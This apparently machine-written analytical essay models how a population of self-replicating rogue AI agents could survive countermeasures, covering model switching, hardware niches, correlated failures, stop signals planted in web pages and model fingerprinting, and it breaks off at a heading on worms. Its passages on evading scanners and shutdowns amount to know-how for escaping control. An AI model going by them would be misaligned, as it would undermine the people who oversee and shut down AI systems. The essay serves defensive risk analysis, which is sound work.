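Suppose that people release $k$ agents independently, and that each person picks model family $i$ with probability $p_i$. The average number of families among the founders is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If every founder leaves equally many descendants, the chance that two agents picked at random from the grown population belong to different families is

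$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

The first factor is the chance that the two agents descend from different founders, and the second is the chance that those founders chose different model families. The table uses the February 2026 shares of new derivatives as a rough stand-in for the model families people would choose for a rogue agent. Qwen's share is 69%, and five small families are assumed to have 2% each.

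| Founders | Average number of families | Chance that two agents are from different families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 100 | 7.3 | 49% |

The last column can't exceed 50% with these shares, so ten founders already bring nine-tenths of the diversity by that measure. But on average they include only about one of the five small families, which could matter a lot if the family a countermeasure misses is a rare one.

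Real founders would probably be more alike than this. People who want an agent to spread would tend to pick the same few capable models, and many of them might follow one published recipe. But one person could also release ten different versions on purpose.

### How copying removes variety

Once several variants are running, they compete for machines, and the one that copies itself fastest tends to replace the others. In an invented example, half of a population doubles every five days and the other half every six, and both lose agents at the same rate. The ratio of fast copiers to slow ones then doubles every 30 days. After 300 days there are about a thousand fast copiers for every slow one. If the available machines can hold only 10,000 agents, about ten slow copiers are left.

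The slow variant is safer while free machines remain, because its numbers can keep growing even as its share falls, and the chance of rescue depends on the number of copies rather than their share. The loss becomes serious once the free machines run out.

Hintze observed a takeover of this kind in a population of 100 tiny language models that reproduced by writing a program to train their offspring. The ancestor copied its program exactly only 5.5% of the time. Over 16 generations, two mutations raised this to 92%, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by copying speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. None of those offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

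The extinction was partly a product of the set-up, because in the wild a variant gains nothing from copies that don't work. A fast copier in a rogue population would have to make working ones. But those copies could all share a weakness that has no effect until somebody designs a countermeasure that exploits it, and by then the slower-copying variants might be gone.

Selection can also stop the production of new variants. In another experiment, the models copied their own weights with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the changes kept breaking the code that did the copying. Twelve populations stopped changing instead. In each, a mutation had added "#0" to the line that altered the weights. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so every later copy was exact. Hintze then prevented exact copies from reproducing, and all 80 populations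 under that rule died out.

These models had only about 11,000 parameters, but the reason for the result is general. Most random changes to a working program are harmful, so a lineage that copies itself exactly does better in the short run than one that makes random changes. A rogue population would therefore probably not build up variety in its weights by chance, even if some agents could alter them.

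### What could keep several variants running

Differences in hardware would preserve some variety. Hintze cites the ecological principle that two species cannot stably share one niche, which implies they can coexist in different ones. A model that needs 61 gigabytes of memory can't replace a smaller rival on a 16-gigabyte gaming card, however well it copies itself on data-centre machines. As long as the population occupies both kinds of machine, it will include at least two variants.

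The small variant is more useful to keep in reserve. If a countermeasure removes the large model, agents with the small one can move onto the empty data-centre machines. Somebody would have to compress the large model before it could replace the small one on smaller machines.

Countermeasures can also favour rare variants. Defenders would presumably write their first scanner for the most common model file, because that would remove the most agents. A variant that copies slowly but is too rare to attract attention could then make up a larger share of the population each time a scanner is deployed. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it occurs in software too. Tierra, a digital ecosystem that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, contained small programs that competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could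 push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own, followed by resistant hosts and then parasites of the parasites.

But Tierra's programs mutated constantly, and exact copies of a model don't. In a rogue population, rarity would protect a variant only if it was still present and countermeasures came often enough to stop the fastest copier from displacing it. New releases by people would do more to maintain variety. If somebody released an agent with a different model every month, the population could regain variants it had lost, much as hybrids carry freshwater genes back into marine stickleback populations.

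### Fetching a model from the store

A population that doesn't carry a useful variant could still download one. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems need not wait for lucky mutations, because they can add adapters, merge models and take code from public libraries. The Brighter Side of News reports that they compare this to bacteria borrowing resistance genes from other species, and to cancers reusing developmental programs already present in the patient's genome. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they also say a language model could first predict what function it needs to survive and then find the code for it.

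This is an argument from analogy, and the direct evidence supports only part of it. Some agents in the Palisade tests by Air and colleagues used Hugging Face unprompted, but they downloaded only the model they were already running. To escape a countermeasure, an agent would also have to notice that other copies were disappearing, work out why, and choose a model that the countermeasure doesn't affect.

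The download is the easy part. At 100 megabits per second, a 13.5-gigabyte file takes 18 minutes and a 119-gigabyte file takes about two hours and 40 minutes.

Only surviving agents can fetch models, so the supply of newly fetched models falls as the population shrinks, just as the supply of new mutants does. This makes the timing of fetching more like mutation than migration, so the rate of fetching replaces the mutation rate $u$ in the earlier formulas for evolutionary rescue. If 1% of agents fetched a new model per generation, that rate would be a million times the mutation rate of $10^{-8}$ in the earlier examples.

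### An agent made of text files

Some agents can change models without downloading anything. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores what makes each agent distinct in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. These files contain the agent's personality and instructions, and the agent can add notes and a history as it works. The rest of the program is public, and a setting selects the model, which can be one on a company's server or an open-weight model. A 13.5-gigabyte model is 270,000 times as large as those files. To reproduce, such an agent only needs to rent or take over a server, install the public program and send the files, which transfer in a fraction of a second.

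This makes the agent much easier to copy but also more dependent on others. If a company cuts off the agent's access to a closed model, the agent could open another account, switch to another company, or install an open-weight model on a machine with a suitable processor.

A new account needs a means of payment, and a local model needs hardware. The replacement model may also be less capable, lose track of long notes or respond badly to instructions tuned for its predecessor. Or it may refuse, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B often did in the Palisade tests. In the earlier formula $R = mq$, where $R$ is the average number of working copies per agent, a switch that halves the success rate $q$ also halves $R$. A population whose $R$ fell from 3.3 to 1.65 would still grow, but one whose $R$ fell from 1.2 to 0.6 would die out.

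Whether the lineage is still the same after a switch to new weights depends on which part one follows, because the text files carry on in an unbroken line while the old weights leave no descendants. Grape growers made a similar switch in the late nineteenth century, when an American insect was killing the roots of European vines. They grafted the vines onto resistant American rootstocks, which replaced the vulnerable part of the plant and kept the grape variety the same.

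When an agent switches models, it keeps whatever is written in its files, such as its stated goals, passwords and notes on which machines are easy to enter. Its skill, its tendency to refuse and the fingerprint of its model file change with the model. A scanner that searches for the old weights would therefore miss the agent, but one that searches for a phrase in its instructions would still find it.

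The files may not stay the same for long either. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on its survival, and 26 of them contained errors after 300 steps. Those models rewrote their whole genome from memory, whereas an agent can copy a file exactly. But agents also summarise and rewrite their own notes, and a new model may understand an old instruction differently. Over many model switches, a lineage could lose any goal that didn't help it spread.

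### Switching before the shutdown

Whether fetching can save a population depends on how many agents switch before the countermeasure reaches them. Nobody has measured how often agents would do this, so all the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 10,000 agents run the same model, that 1% of those still using it switch each day, and that defenders need three days to shut down every agent that still uses it. If none of them disappears until the end of the third day, the number that switch in time is

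$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99^3) = 297,$$

or about 300. If the agents disappear steadily over the three days, only half of them are running at an average moment, and about 150 switch.

The next table shows the first calculation for other rates and speeds.

| Agents that switch per day | Shutdown in 3 hours | Shutdown in 3 days | Shutdown in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 13 | 297 | 2,603 |
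| 10% | 131 | 2,710 | 9,576 |

Many of these switches would fail. If one in three new installations works, and the countermeasure doesn't affect one in five of the chosen models, 300 switches leave 20 agents. At a growth rate of 5% per generation, the formula $1 - e^{-2sn}$ gives them an 86% chance of restarting the population. With 150 switches, ten agents would remain, and the chance would be 63%.

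Agents that already carried a different model would have an advantage because they wouldn't need to install one. At a one-in-three success rate, 300 attempted switches give 100 working agents with new models. If more than 1% of the population carried different models from the start, those agents would outnumber the 100 that switched. A slower shutdown raises that threshold because agents have more time to switch, while in a very fast one, fetching matters very little.

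The calculation also assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for copies of one founder. They run the same weights with nearly the same instructions, so they may well react to the same news in the same way. In the extreme case, all of them switch together, with a 1% chance of this happening each day. The average over three days is still about 300, but there is a 97% chance that none switch and a 3% chance that all 10,000 do. Real agents would fall between full independence and this extreme, because their notes differ and language models choose words partly at random.

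Agents that reason alike may also choose the same new model. If all 300 picked the most popular model of the right size, the population would be as uniform as before when it faced the next countermeasure.

### Deliberate change and blind selection

An agent that can choose its next model is doing something that bacteria can't. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of such deliberate change with that of natural selection in a mathematical model. Each individual takes one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions leaves offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction $p$ of its members choose it. When a fraction $f$ choose it instead, the lineage loses

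$$p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

of its expected logarithmic growth per generation. In the main example, $p$ changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60, and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Everyone else loses about 0.081 per generation.

| How the population adapts | Generations until 99% of the loss is gone |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Individuals also learn, close 10% of the gap per generation and pass this on | 22 |
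| They also try one random improvement per generation before learning | 6.2 |
| They try ten and keep the best | 3.9 |

The first row shows the founder problem in another form. Each tenfold reduction in the starting number of adapted individuals adds about 28 generations, and a population that starts with none never adapts, because the model has no mutation. Learning removes this dependence because badly adapted members can improve instead of having to be replaced. But if learning closed less than 7.8% of the gap per generation, it could be slower than natural selection in the long run.

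The large advantage of deliberate search depends on the strong assumption that every improvement an individual tries moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator identifies the best one. A rogue agent would have no such evaluator. It might see that other agents had gone silent, but an agent deleted by a scanner can't report what gave it away.

Lo and Zhao also analyse the case where the evaluator has the wrong target, in which more search takes the lineage to the wrong behaviour faster. Suppose agents conclude that the scanner matches the name of their model file, when it actually matches the file's fingerprint. They could rename the file a thousand times and still lose every copy. The few agents that happened to carry a different file would survive anyway, because natural selection works without a correct diagnosis. Existing variety is therefore most valuable when the agents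 don't understand the countermeasure.

Agents with some foresight could also create variety before they needed it. Under the same model, a lineage should spread its members over several types when all members face the same risk. For example, suppose that 60% of countermeasures destroy all full-size copies and 40% destroy all compressed ones. The best long-run mixture would be 40% full-size and 60% compressed. The population would lose either 40% or 60% of its members each time and would have to roughly double between countermeasures to maintain its numbers. If every agent used the compressed version, the first countermeasure against compressed copies would wipe out the population. In quiet periods, however, agents that put all their copies on the fastest model would overtake those that spread their copies over several types.

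### The dispute over breeding

All of this assumes that a rogue population exists and that selection acts on it. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that AI development is heading that way. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, because developers and customers decide which models to keep and mostly want obedient and helpful ones. They think natural selection would produce selfish systems only if AIs "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

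The PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). But the three are less confident that breeding will stay under control. Farmers selected animals for milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. They also argue that AI has no single breeder, since many people can copy and modify open-weight models and agent templates cheaply, and some of them select for offensive skill or for getting past filters. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" (quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*).

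Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and criminals who train a model for attacks select for what they want, not for what helps the model reproduce. Boudry argues that such varied goals, if anything, make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

This argument is fairly persuasive about motives, but it does little to reduce the concern about adaptation. Breeders who select for many different traits produce a variety of types, one of which might survive a given countermeasure. The variants would not need to have evolved in the wild, just as a pack of feral dogs can include large and small animals because people bred their ancestors for different sizes.

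Domestication affects how useful the variants would be. A model that developers trained to refuse harmful requests makes a poor rogue agent, and none of the existing models comes from a long line of survivors in a hostile environment. Boudry makes a related point about the virus behind COVID-19, whose ancestors had evolved in wild animals long before it reached people. However, some of the traits that people breed into models would also suit a rogue population. Hobbyists compress models to run on cheap machines and publish versions without the safety training, and developers improve the coding skills that an agent would need to install a copy of itself.

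In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to the experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they make possible a move to uncontrolled evolution. They also argue that breeders can only test how a complex system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders always worked from visible traits too, and managed for millennia without understanding genes.

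The two sides are closer on what would happen after an escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the PNAS paper's warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to evade that control. Boudry agrees that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Boudry's claim that AI is still domesticated is therefore mainly a reason to think that a rogue population is unlikely to arise soon, and is much weaker evidence about how quickly one would adapt.

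Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and ecology until it can be measured, and they propose a formal assessment of how evolvable a deployed system is. The rate at which agents switch models would fit naturally in that assessment. A laboratory could run a few hundred agents on an isolated network, disable their model, and count how many were working with a different one a day later.

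## Would one countermeasure stop all the variants or only some?

Whether one countermeasure would stop all the variants depends on which part of an agent it acts on. A scanner that deletes one model file misses agents that run a different file, but a hosting company that switches off a server stops every agent on it. Variety in models or scaffolds protects a rogue population only against countermeasures that act on models or scaffolds. Even then, different variants often share a weakness. Studies of human programmers and of language models have found that separately made variants fail together much more often than would be expected by chance.

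### What the countermeasure acts on

An agent like OpenClaw may run on a rented server and send its requests to a company's hosted model. The hosting company could shut down the server, the model provider could refuse the requests, payment companies could cut off the money, or security researchers could use a flaw in the scaffold to disable the agent. Internet providers could also block its traffic. An agent that carries an open-weight model doesn't need a model provider, but it needs a processor that can run the model, and defenders could also search for the model file.

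| What the countermeasure acts on | Example | Would variety in models help the population? | Would variety in scaffolds help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight file | A scanner deletes files with a known digital fingerprint | Yes, and even a compressed copy may be different enough | No |
| A behaviour of one model family | Text on a web page makes agents that read it stop | Yes, if some agents run another family | Perhaps, because scaffolds differ in how much of a page they pass to the model |
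| A flaw in one scaffold | Defenders use a bug to shut down the agent program | No | Yes, if some agents use a scaffold without the flawed code |
| Accounts with a model provider | The company closes the accounts | Yes, if agents can switch to another provider or an open-weight model | Slightly, because switching is easier in some scaffolds |
| The security hole used for spreading | Owners of vulnerable machines install an update | Only if another model can find a different way in | Only if another scaffold has tools for a different hole |
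| Hosting | A company switches off the servers | No | No |
| Payments | A currency exchange freezes the agents' funds | Slightly, because small models cost less to run | No |
| Networks | Internet providers block the agents' traffic | No | Sometimes, if scaffolds communicate in different ways |
| Chips | Data centres cut off suspicious users of their processors | Partly, because small models can run on home computers | No |

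Variety in one layer doesn't protect agents against action on a layer they all share. If 10,000 agents run 50 different models on one cloud company's servers, that company can remove them all, whichever model each one runs.

However, one party can rarely shut down a whole shared layer. Every agent needs a machine and a network connection, but thousands of companies and millions of private owners control those. A population spread over many hosts in many countries could therefore survive action by any one host or country, even if all its agents were identical. This protection comes from where the agents run, and more variety in publicly available models and scaffolds would not provide it.

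Acting on a widely shared layer also harms more bystanders. Blocking a model file altered for crime would affect few legitimate users, but blocking every Qwen derivative would break a lot of legitimate software. Defenders would therefore probably start with narrow countermeasures, which a varied rogue population is better able to survive.

Defenders could also combine narrow countermeasures against different layers. Suppose that 60% of agents run one model family, 40% use one scaffold, and the two choices are independent. Stopping every agent that uses either one leaves $0.4 \times 0.6$, or 24% of the population. If everyone who uses the popular scaffold also runs the popular family, 40% remain, because the countermeasure against the scaffold only affects agents that the one against the model family already stops.

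### Programs that fail together

No published study has tested many rogue variants against many countermeasures. The oldest evidence on correlated failure comes from engineers who used variety to try to make software safer. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million.

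Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the main trial of one million random cases. Six versions never failed in the trial, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases.

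If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same case is

$$P_{more} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j).$$

If the programs had failed independently, their observed failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases in a million. There were 1,255, about ten times as many. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, so by chance they should have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, although their programmers studied at different universities.

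About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes on the same parts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to AI coding agents, using five scaffolds, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial screening. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that encloses them.

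Programs from different scaffolds were only somewhat less likely to fail on the same cases. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation only for pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Among these, 55% of the pairs from different scaffolds failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of the pairs from the same scaffold. The scaffolds also ran different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

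These results may understate how much variety would help a rogue population. A vote goes wrong when most versions fail, but a population survives if even one variant survives. In the AI experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so at least 27 survived every case. The results may also overstate the benefit, because the cases were random and people would design a countermeasure to stop as many agents as possible.

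Failures do seem to become more alike when the test is harder. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and tested them on ordinary inputs and on extreme ones, such as the largest input allowed. They scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures lay above chance. For $T$ tests, the score is

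$$Z = \phi\sqrt{T-1},$$

where $\phi$ is the ordinary correlation between the two programs' failures. On ordinary inputs, with ten tests per problem, the average score was 2.04, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. On extreme inputs the score was 3.39 with about 21 tests, which implies nearly 0.8.

The choice of model made the largest difference. The least correlated pair of models scored 0.80 on ordinary inputs, a correlation of about 0.3, while the most similar weak models scored 2.40, a correlation of about 0.8. These figures leave out programs that never failed, so the correlation in a complete set of variants is probably lower. Five programs voting together achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while five programs by the same model achieved only 24%.

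### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Much of the similarity may come from the models themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

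Belonging to the same family explains only a small part of this agreement. In the larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. Two models of average accuracy with different developers and base architectures still agreed on about 40% of their shared errors. An effective number counts families, so it misses some of the similarity between them.

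Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differ. Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite in programming, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies measured different things, so both findings may be correct. Strong models may err mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, while a program can fail a test for many reasons. It is unclear which case a countermeasure would resemble more.

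Different models also tend to respond similarly to open-ended requests, so agents that try to escape a countermeasure may all have the same idea. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models questions with no single right answer and scored the similarity of the responses. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

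That comparison with unrelated questions exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity. In the paper's own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of responses used the river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, and asking for variety in the prompt reliably produced more of it.

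If 80% of agents responded to a countermeasure in the same way, defenders could anticipate that response. The other 20% would be harder to plan for, and in a population of 10,000 that would be 2,000 agents.

### One signal against several models

The most direct evidence comes from attempts to stop malicious agents with text. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) placed four kinds of stop signal on web pages and measured how often agents carrying out harmful tasks halted when they read one. They tested four leading models and an open-weight model with its safety training removed.

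How often agents halted immediately differed about fivefold between models. Averaged over signals and agent set-ups, GPT-5.2 halted immediately in 46% of the trials in which it reached the signal, Qwen3.6 in 26% and Gemma 4 in 9%. The best signal worked in 47% of trials on average and the worst in 4%. Agents that the researchers had set up to resist such signals were considerably harder to stop.

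These differences would let selection act on a mixed population. Suppose that 80% of its agents run Qwen3.6 and 20% run Gemma 4, and that agents which halt never restart. If each model had a fixed chance of halting at every signal, regardless of earlier signals, 12% of the population would remain after ten encounters, and two-thirds of the survivors would run Gemma 4. A population that ran only Qwen3.6 would have 5% left. In practice, an agent that has ignored a signal once may keep ignoring it, which would leave more survivors in both cases.

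A derivative of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed still halted in 19% of trials on average, although two of the four signals almost never worked on it. Lee and colleagues did not test the unaltered Qwen3.5, so it is unknown how much removing the safety training affected the halting rate.

The same signals also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of ordinary tasks without a signal but only 22% with the signal that was most effective overall, a drop most websites could not accept. The experiment also ensured that agents would read the signal, which real defenders can't guarantee, and it tested agents browsing the web rather than copying themselves.

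A signal tuned to one model seems to work mainly within that model's family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers tuned disruptive text on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tried it on seven other models. The text worked in 48% or 61% of trials on the original model, depending on the tuning method. It worked in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen3 models, up to 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

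These researchers were studying attacks on legitimate agents, but a defender's signal would reach a rogue agent in the same way. A mixed population would probably survive a signal tuned to one family, even if it stopped many variants within that family. Defenders would do better to tune the signal on several families at once. Lee and colleagues tuned their best signal this way, and it still stopped fewer than half of the agents on average.

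### What compression and fine-tuning leave unchanged

Most of the variants in the public store are derivatives, so it matters how much of the original model's behaviour they keep. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared copies of a very small Qwen model on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy answered 5% of them differently from the original and was almost exactly as accurate. A 4-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 51% of questions, but much of that difference came from damage to the model, as accuracy fell from 49.5% to 36.8%.

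Compression usually does less harm to larger models, but a compressed copy can still behave differently from the original when their accuracy is equal. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model and its compressed copy each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share of questions both get right could be from 20% to 60%. In the paper's tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the compressed copies often got different questions right even when their accuracy was unchanged.

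Those changes are not spread evenly over a model's decisions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers and help to train other models. A reward model prefers one answer to another by some margin $m$. If compression adds random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that margin, the chance that the preference flips is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

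where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 31% when the margin is half of $\sigma$, 2.3% when it is twice $\sigma$, and about one in 740 when it is three times $\sigma$. In 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred where the margin was below $2\sigma$. One 3-billion-parameter model changed only 2.7% of its decisions at 4 bits.

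If agents respond to signals in a similar way, compression would mostly help them evade countermeasures that barely work. A signal that only just stops the original model, or only just fails to, may have the opposite result on a compressed copy. A signal that works on the original by a wide margin would probably work on nearly all compressed copies.

Fine-tuning changes more but still leaves much in place. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, averaged each model's internal activity separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusal. They then scored how similar this direction was in derivatives and their base models, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

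| Type of derivative | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tune | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merge | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Copy with its safety training removed | About 0.5 |
| Model that another developer trained separately | Nearly 0 |

The measure identified the right base model for all 76 derivatives in one test. This result is consistent with evidence that text that disrupts one model works partly on others in its family and hardly at all on models outside it, but it doesn't prove that related models would respond to the same stop signal.

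The same persistence could help defenders find model files. The scanner in the first section's example looked for an exact fingerprint, which any compression changes. But *modelDNA* (2026) cites at least ten papers describing traces of a model's ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some of the parameters) and quantization. Its own method reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 1% to 2% of the file at 16 bits. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), however, some fingerprints based on parameters weakened clearly after extensive fine-tuning, while another method kept a similarity close to 1.

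A scanner that recognised ancestry would probably have caught the 200 compressed copies in that example along with the other 9,800. It would still need access to the agents' disks, and it would flag every legitimate copy of models in the same family, so somebody would have to decide which ones to delete.

### Fifty variants and one countermeasure

A calculation shows how much correlation matters. Suppose that a population contains 50 variants, and that each has a 5% chance of surviving a countermeasure. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

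$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92.$$

Real countermeasures differ in strength, which makes the variants' chances correlated. A poor countermeasure leaves many variants running, and a good one leaves none. The beta-binomial model represents this by giving each countermeasure its own survival chance, which applies to every variant. That chance follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average chance of survival is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the correlation between any two variants is

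$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

For an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.95. Most countermeasures then stop nearly every variant, and a few stop almost none. The chance that all 50 variants fail is

$$\frac{0.95}{1} \times \frac{1.95}{2} \times \frac{2.95}{3} \times \dots \times \frac{49.95}{50} = 0.80,$$

so the chance that at least one survives is about 20%.

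| Correlation between variants | Chance that at least one survives | Independent variants with the same chance | Average number that survive, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 50 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 8 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 2 | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the benefit of having 50 variants, if the benefit is measured as the equivalent number of independent variants. The programming study by Nogueira and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The chance of survival would be 32% at the lower correlation and 10% at the higher one, but these figures are only an illustration because the study concerned failed software tests.

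Correlation doesn't change the average number of survivors, which is 2.5 variants in every row, but it makes the outcome closer to all or nothing. A highly correlated population usually dies out, but when it survives, it still has much of its variety when it faces the next countermeasure.

Families produce a similar result. If the 50 variants belong to two independent families of 25, and each family survives or fails as a whole, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%. The effective number of families among the new derivatives of February 2026 is also two. The average correlation between two variants is 0.49, almost the same as in the 20% example. Average correlation is therefore not enough to predict survival, which also depends on whether one variant can survive when others in its family fail.

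A rogue population would gain more from one unrelated model than from dozens of compressed or fine-tuned copies of the models it already had. When the modeled correlation is 0.5, doubling the number of variants from 50 to 100 raises the chance of survival only from 20% to 23%. In the two-family case, adding variants to either family would not help at all, but a third independent family would raise the chance from 10% to 14%.

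These figures depend heavily on the assumed 5%. If each family had a 20% chance of surviving, two families would give a 36% chance that at least one survived. Nobody has measured this probability for any real countermeasure, and it would surely differ between a file scanner and a coordinated shutdown of servers.

### How fast the survivors recover

A countermeasure that leaves a few agents running may only buy time. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 agents survive and that their number doubles every five days. To recover, they need

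$$\log_2\frac{10{,}000}{200} = 5.6$$

doublings, which take about 28 days if defenders do nothing else. The doubling time is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that enough suitable machines are still available.

Removing more agents adds little time to the recovery. If only 20 agents survived instead of 200, recovery would take 45 days. A countermeasure that removed only the most common family, which accounts for 69% of agents, would leave 3,100, and the population would return to 10,000 in a little over eight days.

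The defenders' response in those days depends on why the 200 survived. If they were lucky, the same countermeasure should work again. After a week they would number about 530, and a second scan that removed 98% would leave 11. A third scan a week later would probably leave one or none. But if the 200 survived because they run a different model, repeating the scan would achieve nothing, and they would number about 1,400 after two weeks.

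Defenders would then need a new countermeasure that works on the surviving variant. They would at least have a narrower target, because the recovering population would consist only of the survivors' descendants and any models the survivors had since downloaded. If the new countermeasure took longer than 28 days to develop, the population would be back at full size before it was ready.

Steady removal could achieve more than occasional large strikes. A population that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day, so removing 13% of the agents each day would stop it from growing. Removing 10% a day would still let it grow, but its recovery would take nearly four months instead of 28 days. Daily removal would have to reach all the surviving variants, so it would probably have to act on something they share, such as hosting companies or the security holes they use to spread.

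## Did existing variants help computer worms and botnets survive?

Computer worms are the closest historical parallel to a rogue AI population, because they copy themselves from machine to machine while people try to stop them. Many of them build botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines controlled by whoever runs the malware. In three well-documented cases, existing variants mattered less than biology might suggest. Existing variants helped the Mirai botnets survive a fix to one kind of router. But WannaCry got around its kill switch through copies that people edited afterwards, and Emotet was gone for more than nine months before somebody rebuilt it.

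### Mirai and its published code

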